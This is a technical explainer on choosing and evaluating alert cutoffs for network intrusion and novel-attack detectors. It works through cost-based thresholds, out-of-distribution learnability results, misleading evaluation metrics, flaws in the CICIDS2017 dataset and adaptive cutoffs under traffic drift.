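Prophet Security, a security vendor, found in its survey *State of AI in the SOC 2026* that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems.) At 45 minutes each, an analyst can finish about 11 investigations in an eight-hour day. At that rate, false alarms would occupy 94 analysts full time under the 0.01% cutoff and about 9,400 under the 1% cutoff.

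Actual teams are much smaller. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation has seven people, receives 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37% of them. That is about 230 investigations per person, or two minutes each, so either most are very brief or software handles much of the investigation. The survey was commissioned by Crogl, which sells software for investigating alerts.

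Other surveys had similar findings. Techzine reports that respondents to a survey by the vendor Vectra AI left 63% of alerts unaddressed, although the daily number of alerts had fallen from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. According to the training organisation SANS, two thirds of teams could not keep pace in 2025.

Logs provide firmer evidence than surveys. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation.

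The difference between a benign trigger and a false alarm matters to analysts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives*, partly because earlier research had found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. The interviewees used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it and attributed most unwanted alerts to benign triggers. The monthly maintenance job from the earlier example would be a benign trigger for an open-set detector, since it really is unfamiliar.

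Too many unwanted alerts can also make people distrust the real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, in which the security team ignored a new detection tool's alarm about the malware.

Analysts who investigate an alarm can still reach the wrong answer. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases from their own security operations centre. The analysts judged correctly whether an alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Alarms labelled only "suspicious" may be even harder to assess, because they give analysts less information than alarms labelled with a specific attack.

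### Choosing a cutoff by expected cost

If the operator can put a price on both errors, the best cutoff follows from the score distributions. Let a false alarm cost $C_F$ and a missed attack flow cost $C_M$. The expected cost per flow in the example is

$$L(t) = (1-\pi)\,C_F\,[1-\Phi(t)] + \pi\,C_M\,\Phi(t-2).$$

Raising the cutoff slightly avoids some false alarms but misses some attack flows. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the densities of benign and attack scores, this happens when

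$$\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}.$$

For the two normal distributions, the left side is $e^{2t-2}$, so

$$t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\,C_M}.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs \$10 and a missed attack flow costs \$10,000. The best cutoff is then 3.30, where a flow has about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. At that cutoff, the detector raises 4,800 false alarms a day and misses 90% of the attack flows. The total cost is about \$950,000 a day, only 5% less than having no detector.

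The answer changes a lot if the attack is different. The costs per error are the same in every row:

| Attack flows a day | Average attack score | Best cutoff | False alarms a day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3.30 | 4,800 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.15 | 157,000 | 56% |
| 100 | 3 | 3.04 | 12,000 | 51% |
| 100 | 1 | 5.11 | 2 | 99.998% |

The operator can estimate the false alarm rate from benign traffic, although the conformal rank rule requires at least 9,999 calibration flows for a 0.01% target. Analysts' working time gives a rough cost per false alarm. But the first two columns describe attacks that nobody has seen, so benign traffic contains no information about them. Past incidents help little because there are few of them and counting them does not show how the next new type of attack will score. Yang and colleagues had records of only 11 successful attacks in the four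 years their alerts covered.

A more practical rule is to set the cutoff by how many alarms the team can investigate. A team with time for 60 investigations a day can handle a false alarm rate of 0.0006%, which puts the cutoff at 4.38. Setting this cutoff requires only benign data, but a lot of it. In the example, it catches about one of the 100 attack flows, but the operator can't know that in advance.

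### What a detector can learn from known traffic

Theorists have studied how far this ignorance limits any possible detector. They call novel inputs "out-of-distribution". Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a method that trains only on known data and measure the resulting rule by

$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}} + \alpha R^{\text{out}},$$

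where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on known inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on novel ones and $\alpha$ the weight on novel inputs, such as their share of the total. Detection is learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the best available rule as its training set grows. It must do so for every combination of known and novel data under consideration, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is generally impossible when known and novel data overlap. In the example, if both errors were equally harmful, the best cutoff would be 1 when half of all flows were attacks and 6.8 when 1 in 100,000 were. The benign training data would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the two cutoffs. Choosing would require knowing how common the attack is, even if the exact distribution of its scores were known.

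AUC depends on what attacks look like, though not on how common they are. Suppose that for some feature, benign flows centre on 0 and a novel attack centres on either 2 or −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking flows from high to low gives an AUC of 0.92 against the first attack and 0.08 against the second. Ranking them by distance from 0 gives 0.86 against both. No ranking achieves 0.92 against both, and nobody can tell from the benign data which attack will come. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

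In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove, for rules of any complexity, that even a complete absence of overlap is not enough. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and novel data could lie in any of them. A detector that rejects every input in the gaps also rejects new benign ones, while a detector that accepts those benign inputs may let novel data through.

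Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. If novel inputs always lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from all possible benign inputs, the detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer benign ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if benign and novel inputs do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either one can change.

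The amount of data required can be enormous. If benign traffic filled a ball of radius $5\tau$ in a space of 80 features, covering it with balls of radius $\tau$ would take at least $5^{80}$, or about $10^{56}$, training flows. Real traffic probably occupies a much smaller part of the space, but an operator still cannot verify the assumption about $\tau$ for attacks that do not exist yet.

These theorems concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do better because benchmark data has helpful properties and the tests reflect average cases. Good average performance is less reassuring in security, where an attacker can search for the worst case.

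### Improving the score

No cutoff can separate an attack from benign traffic if both have the same distribution of scores. Nearly identical distributions may explain why the Energy-based Flow Classifier missed botnet traffic, port scans and web attacks when they were absent from its training data.

Better features can move the attack and benign scores further apart. If a new feature raised the attack's average score from 2 to 4 without changing the benign scores, the miss rate at the 0.01% cutoff would fall from 96% to 39%. Irrelevant features bring the scores closer together. Suppose the detector adds three pure-noise measurements to the original score and rescales the total to keep the benign standard deviation at 1. The attack's average falls from 2 to 1, and the miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate rises from 63% to 91%.

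Ahmad and Ahmed (2026), in *BARS*, try to reduce false alarms by selecting features before training. They give feature $j$ the score

$$S_j = \sum_{c} |\mu_{c,j} - \mu_{0,j}|,$$

where $\mu_{0,j}$ is the feature's average for benign traffic and $\mu_{c,j}$ its average for attack type $c$. Their earlier method, Classwise Mean Deviation (CMD), measures deviations from the average of all traffic, which shifts toward the attacks when these dominate the training data. BARS then works down the ranking and skips features that correlate too strongly with one it has already selected.

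BARS lowered the false alarm rate in some tests and raised it in others. On UNSW-NB15, where attacks outnumber benign flows, a neural network using 20 features had a false alarm rate of 32.2% with BARS and 38.0% with CMD. On CICDDoS2019, which is almost all attacks, BARS reduced the rate from 6.3% to 4.8% with five features but increased it from 3.8% to 4.9% with 30. On CICIDS2017, where most flows are benign, BARS had more false alarms than CMD at three of the five feature counts.

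No difference reached statistical significance. With five paired results per comparison, a two-sided version of the test could not have reached the 5% level even if all five differences had been in the same direction. The abstract gives a maximum reduction of 32%, but the largest in the main results is 23%.

Ahmad and Ahmed acknowledge that tuning the classifier's cutoff reduced false alarms more on the two datasets dominated by attacks, to 21.8% on UNSW-NB15 and 0.3% on CICDDoS2019. They also tested only known attack types. BARS ranks a feature low if known attacks look benign on it, but a novel attack might stand out on that feature. Selecting features to reduce false alarms could therefore make the detector worse at catching new attacks.

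### Making each alarm cheaper

An operator who cannot improve the score can still reduce the cost of a false alarm. If that cost fell from \$10 to 10 cents in the cost example, the best cutoff would drop from 3.30 to 1. The detector would raise 1.6 million false alarms a day, but the total daily cost would fall from about \$950,000 to \$317,000 because the miss rate would be only 16%. This assumes that the cheaper review still catches every real attack the detector flags.

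False alarms do more harm when a system blocks every suspicious flow, because they interrupt legitimate work. With the 1% cutoff, such a system would block 100,000 benign flows a day. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business. Target's staff had turned off their tool's ability to delete malware automatically. But the centre that Yang and colleagues studied has used a router since 2020 to respond to some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the addresses involved.

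Suspicious flows can instead go to a slower second test, such as the packet inspection that Pontes and colleagues had in mind for their classifier. Suppose this test flags 80% of the attack flows it receives and 0.1% of the benign ones, independently of the first score. The 5% cutoff followed by this test catches 51 attack flows and raises 500 false alarms, while the 0.01% cutoff alone catches four attack flows and raises 1,000 false alarms. The second test has to use new information, because a similar calculation on the same features would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

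Software can also speed up investigation. Prophet Security found that 72% of teams already using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. A one-quarter cut lets the same team handle a third more alarms. Crowley reports in the 2026 SANS survey that 79% of centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

Another approach is to group related alarms into a single case. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) lists grouping among the common ways to reduce analysts' workload, along with classifying alerts and ranking them by priority. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a compromised server and its attacker set off about 1,100 alerts. An analyst could review 1,069 of them together because they came from repeated attempts to log in to other machines over the web.

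A detector can also score groups of flows. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a related approach with waiting-time policies, an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose the detector groups flows by source, ten at a time, adds up their scores and divides by $\sqrt{10}$. If the flows are independent, the scores of benign groups still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the scores of groups of ten attack flows have a mean of 6.3. With a cutoff of 4.26, the detector would raise about 10 false alarms a day from a million benign groups and catch 98% of the attack groups. About half of its alarms would be real.

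Real flows from one source are rarely independent. If the correlation between scores in a group were 0.5, the detector would miss 94% of the attack groups at the same false alarm rate. Attackers can also spread their activity out. If only two of the ten independent flows in a group belonged to the attack, the group's average score would be 1.3, lower than a single attack flow's score, and the detector would miss 99.9% of such groups.

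## Testing a detector on attacks it has not seen

Nobody can measure misses on attacks that do not exist yet, so researchers hide some known attacks during training and use them as stand-ins. A fair test has five steps:

1. Remove every flow of one attack type from the training and calibration data.
2. Train on the oldest traffic, calibrate on more recent traffic and test on the newest.
3. Fix the cutoff before scoring any test flow.
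4. At that cutoff, record the false alarm rate, the share of known flows that keep their correct label, and how many flows of the hidden attack end up labelled benign, suspicious or as the wrong attack.
5. Repeat this for every attack type and several random starts, and report each attack separately.

Published tests often skip some of these steps, usually in ways that make the detector look better.

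### Which attacks to hide

In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) attached six rejection methods to a neural network. They trained the network on benign traffic and three attack types from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, then tested it on the other types. They did this three times, each with a different set of attack types for training.

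The choice of known attacks could greatly change how often a new attack was rejected. A nearest-neighbour distance test rejected 1% of a denial-of-service attack labelled D-http when the known attacks included password guessing over FTP, but 100% when they included password guessing over SSH. In the third set, where D-http and the FTP attack were both new, most of the methods rejected the two at nearly the same rate, so their flows probably look alike. When the FTP attack was known, the network may therefore have labelled D-http as that attack, which would still raise an alert. Corsini and Yang count only rejections as successes, so their figures do not distinguish attacks labelled as the wrong attack from attacks labelled as normal traffic.

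Pooling the attacks can also hide differences between them. With the second set of known attacks, the distance test rejected 59.5% of all unseen attack flows, but the average of its rejection rates for the eight attack types was 82%. The two figures differ because half of the flows came from one flood attack, and the test rejected only 20% of those.

Leaving one attack type out of training is an easy test if similar attacks stay in the training data. *SAFE-NID* (Matejek, Gehani and colleagues, 2025) used neural networks to label individual packets as benign or malicious, and left each of 14 attack types in CICIDS2017 out of training in turn. One network still caught 94% of password-guessing attacks on websites and 75% of a web-server flood called DoS Hulk, but only 0.3% of password-guessing attacks over FTP or SSH and 8% of Infiltration packets.

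Matejek and colleagues then added a separate density test, which checks whether the network's internal features look normal for the label it assigned. They evaluated it on only three of the 14 attack types (FTP password guessing, SSH password guessing and Infiltration), because these had many packets and the classifier had missed nearly all of those packets when the attack type was new to it. The test might do worse on untested attacks such as slowloris, of which the classifier caught 17%.

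Some attack types have too few examples to support a conclusion. Wilkie and colleagues withheld only Heartbleed and SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, from training. Even if a detector caught all 11 Heartbleed flows in CICIDS2017 and the flows were independent, its true detection rate could be as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level. SQL injection was not completely unfamiliar, because the training data still included two other kinds of web attack.

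### Splitting by time

Random splits put near-copies of training flows in the test data, as they do in the calibration data, and these copies look more familiar than future traffic would. Wilkie and colleagues divided every known class in half, and Corsini and Yang divided each class 70 to 30. Neither study describes a split by date.

Matejek and colleagues trained on UNSW-NB15, recorded in early 2015, and tested on CICIDS2017, recorded in July 2017. Between the two recordings, the share of web pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 30% to 60%. The accuracy of their main classifier, a transformer, fell from over 99% to 40% on a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious packets.

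With a cutoff that rejected 5% of the 2015 packets, the density test rejected 73% of the 2017 packets. Matejek and colleagues count this as a success because the classifier could no longer be trusted. An operator would not, because even if the test rejected every malicious packet, it must also have rejected at least 46% of the benign ones. The two datasets come from different networks and use different software to generate traffic, so the passage of time explains only part of the change.

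Corsini and Yang had the same problem when they tested their detectors on CICIDS2017. Combinations of detectors rejected nearly all of its attacks, including types that had been in the training data, but they also rejected more than 70% of its benign traffic. The detectors were mostly responding to the change of network.

### Setting the cutoff without test data

Corsini and Yang set each cutoff so that the detector accepted 95% of known validation traffic, including known attacks. This is the usual percentile method. For ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from a class while allowing for its spread, they also used attacks left out of the evaluation, among them Infiltration. They had excluded Infiltration because neither the network nor the detectors handled it well, so the results omit a hard case.

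The study's best detection rates came from combining detectors. A group of 12 that flagged a flow whenever any member did caught between 93% and 99% of unseen attack flows, but it raised the false alarm rate on benign validation traffic from 5% to as much as 36%. Under the same rule, 12 independent detectors with 5% false alarms each would together reach 46%, so much of the increase follows from the rule itself. A group of three caught 92% to 97% with about half as many false alarms. Determining whether combining detectors helps would require comparing the group with a single detector at the same false alarm rate.

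Matejek and colleagues took their cutoffs from the test data, at the points where the density test rejected 5% or 15% of known packets. At 5%, the transformer version rejected every packet of the FTP and SSH attacks and 78% of the Infiltration packets, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. These results are useful, but the cutoffs were chosen to produce those false alarm rates on the same data, so the experiment cannot show whether a cutoff chosen earlier would have kept the rate at 5%.

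They also report which internal layer worked best for each network. For the transformer, the best layer for Infiltration was different from the best layer for the other two attacks. An operator facing a new attack would not know which layer to use.

A more serious leak occurs when researchers use the "unknown" attacks to choose the cutoff. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) put a fifth of the samples from each unknown class into the validation data and the rest into the test data, then chose the cutoff and other settings by validation performance. The cutoff was therefore fitted to these classes before the test, even though the classifier had never trained on them.

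*RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using different attack types for each purpose. On CICIDS2017, it uses five known classes, two validation classes and four unknown test classes. Its detector learns a point for each known class that represents what the class is not, and rejects flows that are too close to all of these points. Zhang and colleagues used validation data to set the cutoff, but they do not report how many known or unknown flows it rejected. Wilkie and colleagues leave the cutoff to the security team, which would pick an acceptable false alarm rate and set the cutoff on benign traffic kept out of training.

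### What the usual measures leave out

Many papers avoid the question of the cutoff by reporting measures that cover all cutoffs or choose one after the fact.

AUROC is another name for AUC, here the probability that a novel input scores higher than a known one. A random scorer gets 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall. One class is called positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that the detector finds at a given cutoff. Precision is the share of the inputs it labels positive that are actually positive. A random scorer gets an AUPRC equal to the share of inputs that are positive, so a value that is excellent on one test set can be no better than random on another.

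The false positive rate at 95% true positives, often written FPR@95, is the share of negative inputs that a detector labels positive when its cutoff is set so that it finds 95% of the positive inputs.

The two-distribution example from the previous section shows how these measures can disagree. Attack A is the attack from that example, with a mean score of 2 and the same spread as benign traffic. Attack B is new, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

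| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Benign flows rejected when the detector catches 95% of the attack | 36% | 61% |
| Attack flows accepted when the detector accepts 95% of benign flows | 36% | 25% |
| Attack flows accepted when the detector accepts 99.9% of benign flows | 86% | 52% |

The detector scores better on attack A by AUROC and by the first of the two 95% measures. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it catches more than three times as much of attack B as of attack A. Because attacks are rare, only low false alarm rates matter in practice, and they make up a tiny part of the AUROC.

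None of these measures depends on the cutoff the operator has set. Suppose traffic changes after calibration and every score rises by 1, for benign flows and attacks alike. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC, AUPRC and FPR@95 don't change. But a cutoff set to raise false alarms on 5% of benign flows now raises them on 26%.

### Which class is positive

The two middle rows of the table both show the false positive rate at 95% true positives, but they define the positive class differently. In the first, attacks are positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. In the second, known traffic is positive, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepted. For attack B, the rate is 61% under one convention and 25% under the other.

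Many papers on open-set recognition treat known data as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar. For example, Souza and colleagues cite an image recognition result in which ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a 95% true positive rate. A security analyst could easily mistake these figures for false alarm rates, but the test fixed the rejection rate for known images at 5%. In attack detection, a false positive in this sense is not always a missed attack, because the detector may label the novel input as a known attack.

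Wilkie and colleagues treat attacks as the positive class, the opposite convention. Their contrastive method trains a network to place benign flows close together and known attacks far from them, then scores new flows by distance from the benign centre. Its FPR@95 was 0.73% for Heartbleed and 0.33% for SQL injection, compared with an average of 0.02% for known attacks. Because there are only 11 Heartbleed flows, detecting at least 95% of them requires detecting all 11, so a single low-scoring flow can determine the result. On a network with 10 million benign flows a day, a rate of 0.73% would still mean 73,000 false alarms daily.

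They also report OpenAUC, which they define as accuracy on known classes multiplied by AUROC for telling known classes from unknown ones. The multi-class version of their method scored 0.969, compared with 0.799 for the best existing method. However, the accuracy is calculated as if the classifier rejected nothing, so the rejections that a real cutoff would cause do not lower the score.

AUROC does not change when the positive class does, but AUPRC can change a great deal. Zhang and colleagues calculated it both ways on CICIDS2017:

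| Method | AUROC | AUPRC, known flows positive | AUPRC, unknown flows positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.707 | 0.973 | 0.105 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.297 |
| RPM-Net | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.652 |

Even softmax confidence seems excellent when known flows are treated as positive, but it is clearly poor when unknown flows are. The Extreme Value Machine and RPM-Net are tied on the first two measures, but unknown flows are far more common among RPM-Net's highest-scoring flows. On UNSW-NB15, RPM-Net's two AUPRC values were 0.851 and 0.856, which suggests a more even mix of known and unknown flows.

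### Rereading the comparison with OCN

The meaning of the Energy-based Flow Classifier's results also depends on which class is treated as positive. Souza and colleagues compared the classifier with ODIN, OCN and Baseline. Baseline uses softmax confidence, and OCN is a neural network that assigns each flow to the class with the nearest average. They used the version of CICIDS2017 prepared by OCN's developers, which has 256 features taken from packet headers. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC with known flows as the positive class.

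| Hidden attack | Energy-based classifier | Baseline | ODIN | OCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS slowloris | 0.693 / 0.983 | 0.172 / 0.541 | 0.718 / 0.668 | 0.926 / 0.924 |
| DoS Slowhttp | 0.658 / 0.987 | 0.093 / 0.517 | 0.473 / 0.498 | 0.836 / 0.806 |
| Botnet | 0.992 / 1.000 | 0.447 / 0.638 | 0.869 / 0.887 | 0.974 / 0.980 |
| Average of all six attacks | 0.859 / 0.993 | 0.397 / 0.628 | 0.761 / 0.764 | 0.938 / 0.935 |

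OCN has the better average AUROC, and the energy-based classifier has the better average AUPRC. Souza and colleagues take the AUPRC results as a sign that their classifier is the least likely to mistake unknown flows for known ones.

The DoS Slowhttp row makes that doubtful. An AUROC of 0.658 is not far above chance, yet the AUPRC is 0.987. A random scorer's AUPRC follows from the class counts. After the researchers limited the three largest attack classes to 50,000 flows each, the known classes contained 280,668 flows, assuming that none of the six hidden attack types counted as known. A fifth of these went into the test, or about 56,134. If all 6,786 DoS Slowhttp flows were also in the test, a random scorer would get

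$$\frac{56{,}134}{56{,}134 + 6{,}786} \approx 0.89.$$

So 0.987 is much less impressive than it looks. It is also too high for this mix of flows. If $A$ is the AUROC and $k$ the number of unknown flows per known flow, the highest possible AUPRC is

$$1 - k \ln\frac{1+k}{A+k}.$$

A ranking reaches this maximum when it rates a share $A$ of the known flows as more familiar than every unknown flow and the rest as less familiar than any unknown flow. Here $k$ is 0.121, and the maximum is 0.956.

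The reported value is possible if the test included only a fifth of the DoS Slowhttp flows, matching the split for the known classes. The maximum would then be 0.990 and a random scorer would get 0.976, so the energy-based classifier's 0.987 would be only 0.011 better than chance.

The other methods' AUPRC values do not fit either version of the test. Setting $A$ to zero in the formula gives the lowest AUPRC any ranking can have, which is 0.73 with all the DoS Slowhttp flows and 0.91 with a fifth of them. Baseline's 0.517 and ODIN's 0.498 are below both. Those figures must come from a different mix of flows or a different choice of positive class, so the AUPRC columns are not comparable.

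AUROC does not depend on the mix, so it is the safer basis for comparison. By AUROC, OCN was clearly better at detecting the two slow denial-of-service attacks and web attacks, and the energy-based classifier was slightly better on Infiltration and botnet traffic. Souza and colleagues point out that the features were designed for OCN. Whether a detector can recognise a new attack depends heavily on the features. Souza and colleagues' classifier had flagged about 80% of both slow attacks but almost no botnet traffic when it used the original flow features. Botnet traffic became one of the easiest attacks to separate when it used the packet-header features.

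### Faults in the test data

Most of these tests use CICIDS2017, which has serious faults. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the dataset in detail in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. Bugs in CICFlowMeter, the tool that turned its packets into flows, caused some of the faults. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, sorted the faults into five groups: duplicated features, wrongly calculated features, misidentified protocols, inconsistent handling of the end of a connection, and doubtful labels. They also wrote a new tool to extract the flows again. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports labelling errors and problems with the packet capture.

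CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor dataset on which Corsini and Yang trained their detectors, is not a safe replacement for CICIDS2017. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined errors in both.

Such faults can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If an attack flow is labelled benign, rejecting it counts as a false alarm. If the extraction tool splits off the harmless end of an attack connection and labels it as an attack, the detector can get credit for recognising the tool's mistake. Some attacks in CICIDS2017 failed before delivering anything malicious. Matejek and colleagues kept the packets from these attacks because they consider an unfolding attack worth detecting.

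Simulated traffic can also contain shortcuts. Matejek and colleagues found that only two attack packets in CICIDS2017 used UDP, one of the two main transport protocols. They removed the protocol field so that their classifier could not learn to treat UDP as a sign of benign traffic. The FTP attack's packets carry only 44 bytes of content on average, and zeros fill the rest of the classifier's 1,500-byte input. This unusual shortness may partly explain the perfect detection of the attack.

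Two papers that name CICIDS2017 may have used very different data, so a detection rate from one version is a poor guide to the rate on another. The OCN developers' version has 5,330 Infiltration flows and 9,859 Heartbleed flows, compared with 36 and 11 in the original, and 62,639 benign flows, compared with 2.27 million. Wilkie and colleagues used Lycos2017, a corrected version with about 1.8 million flows, and Matejek and colleagues worked with more than 30 million packets.

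KDD Cup '99 is old, and at least three quarters of its original records were duplicates, which Cruz and colleagues removed for their W-SVM test. If the duplicates are left in, a detector can score thousands of correct answers by recognising the same record.

### Evaluating at an operational cutoff

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, propose making the choice of cutoff part of the test. They point out that AUROC values don't tell an engineer which cutoff to use. They also criticise curves that report accuracy at a fixed rate of accepted unknowns, because the cutoff that produces that rate depends on the unknowns in the test.

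Their measure, operational open-set accuracy, combines two rates:

$$A(t) = \alpha\,\text{CCR}(t) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{URR}(t)$$

Here CCR is the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly at cutoff $t$, and URR is the share of unknown inputs that it rejects. The weight $\alpha$ reflects the expected share of known inputs or the relative importance of the two goals. The engineer finds the cutoff that maximises $A(t)$ on validation data containing known inputs and surrogate unknowns, then tests that cutoff, unchanged, on different unknowns.

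Suppose the known flows score like the benign traffic in the example above, the surrogate attacks score like attack A, and the classifier labels every accepted known flow correctly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best cutoff is 1, which gives an accuracy of 84%. If the attacks in the test have a mean score of 1 instead of 2, the same cutoff rejects only half of them and the accuracy falls to 67%. A cutoff chosen on the test data would have reached 69%, so the harder attack accounts for 15 points of the drop and the cutoff for two. AUROC cannot separate these two effects.

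Cruz and colleagues tested the idea on large image collections, where methods did not always rank as they did by AUROC. Rabinowitz (2025) later reported operational accuracy for several methods on four image-recognition networks. Plain softmax confidence beat SCALE, a newer method that Cruz and colleagues had selected from a leaderboard, in 15 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of the choice of networks and images.

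Attack detection needs a different weighting because Cruz and colleagues designed the measure mainly for uses that are not security-sensitive. In a supplement, they suggest $\alpha = 0.17$ for high-risk uses, where rejecting harmful inputs matters most. With attack A as the surrogate, that weight would move the cutoff to 0.21, and the detector would reject 96% of the surrogate attacks but also 42% of benign traffic. Setting $\alpha$ to the actual share of known flows causes the opposite problem. If only 1 flow in 100,000 is a novel attack, a detector that accepts everything scores 99.999%.

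The proposal's useful idea is to choose the cutoff on one set of data and test it on another, and an operator can do this without combining the two rates into one number. The operator uses recent benign traffic to set a cutoff that meets its limit on false alarms. Attacks set aside for validation can help it choose between detectors at that limit, and a separate group of hidden attacks then shows how much each detector would have missed.

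## Adjusting the cutoff from unlabelled traffic

A static cutoff is set once and works as intended only while benign traffic keeps scoring as it did in the calibration set. Drift, a change in the distribution of traffic over time, can shift those scores, and an adaptive cutoff moves during use to compensate. Several methods adjust the cutoff using only the scores of new traffic, without labels, but an operator cannot tell from the scores alone which rejected flows were harmless.

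### How a static cutoff goes stale

In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, benign flows have a mean of 0, and a cutoff of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Then staff start using a new video-calling tool, and the mean benign score rises by 0.5. The false alarm rate becomes

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - 0.5) = 12.6\%.$$

On the example network, this means 1.26 million false alarms a day instead of 500,000. The same drift raises the false alarm rate proportionally more at stricter cutoffs. At a cutoff of 3.719, the rate rises more than sixfold, from 0.01% to 0.064%.

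Downward drift is easier to overlook because it reduces false alarms. If all scores fall by 0.5, the false alarm rate drops to 1.6%, but the miss rate for an attack whose average score was 2 rises from 36% to 56%.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, distinguish three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in how often certain features occur, and label shift is a change in the share of each class. Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in which label goes with the same features, as when a new malware family looks just like harmless software. Unlabelled scores can't reveal this kind of drift, because the features look the same as before.

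### Watching the rejection rate

An operator can often notice drift by counting rejections. With a 5% rejection rate, 1,000 independent flows should produce about 50 rejections, give or take seven. After the drift in the example, they would produce about 126. Real flows are correlated, so the count varies more, and comparing whole days or the same hour in different weeks is safer.

A higher count is not enough to identify its cause. If benign traffic had not changed but the attack with an average score of 2 made up 13% of all flows, the rejection rate would also be about 12.6%.

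Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent, a malware detector that rejects drifting inputs instead of accepting an ageing classifier's predictions for them. After the classifier predicts a class, Transcendent calculates the input's p-value for that class, almost as in the conformal rank rule. It rejects the input if the p-value is below the class's cutoff.

Transcendent chooses its cutoffs by random search rather than deriving them from a target rate. It tries up to 100,000 combinations on labelled calibration data. Among those that reject less than 15% of all examples, it keeps the one with the best F1 score on accepted examples. The cutoffs then stay fixed.

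Barbero and colleagues tested this on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014, then tested month by month on apps from the next four years. The table shows F1 scores averaged over those 48 months for three ways of choosing the calibration examples.

| Calibration | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
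| Ten parts, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| Ten models, majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

Cutoffs on the classifier's own probabilities worked far worse. F1 scores on the accepted apps were 0.388 to 0.532, little different from those with no rejection.

The zeros in the last column indicate that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues take them to mean that it would have mislabelled every rejected app, but F1 does not count harmless apps that are labelled correctly, so Transcendent may have rejected many of those.

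The rejection rate started near its calibrated level and rose each year. Rejections averaged 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80. They suggest treating a rising rate as a warning that gives engineers time to update the classifier.

Their test also corrects a weakness in the evaluation of Transcend, the system they built on. That evaluation simulated drift by joining two malware collections, which made the change unusually abrupt. By one measure, the difference between the training and test distributions was more than three times as large in that evaluation as in the new one.

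Transcendent leaves its cutoffs in place and lets rejections increase. This is sensible when the classifier would have misclassified the extra rejected inputs. But if benign traffic has merely changed, the extra rejections create work for no benefit, and moving the cutoff is more attractive.

### A sliding-window percentile

The simplest adaptive cutoff is a percentile of recent scores. The detector keeps the latest $n$ scores in a window and places the cutoff at their 95th percentile. For each new flow, it:

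1. compares the flow's score with the current cutoff
2. adds the score to the window and drops the oldest one
3. recalculates the percentile

In the example, when the window contains equal numbers of old and new scores, the cutoff is 1.95 and the false alarm rate is 7.4%. Once the window contains only new traffic, the cutoff reaches 2.145 and the false alarm rate returns to 5%.

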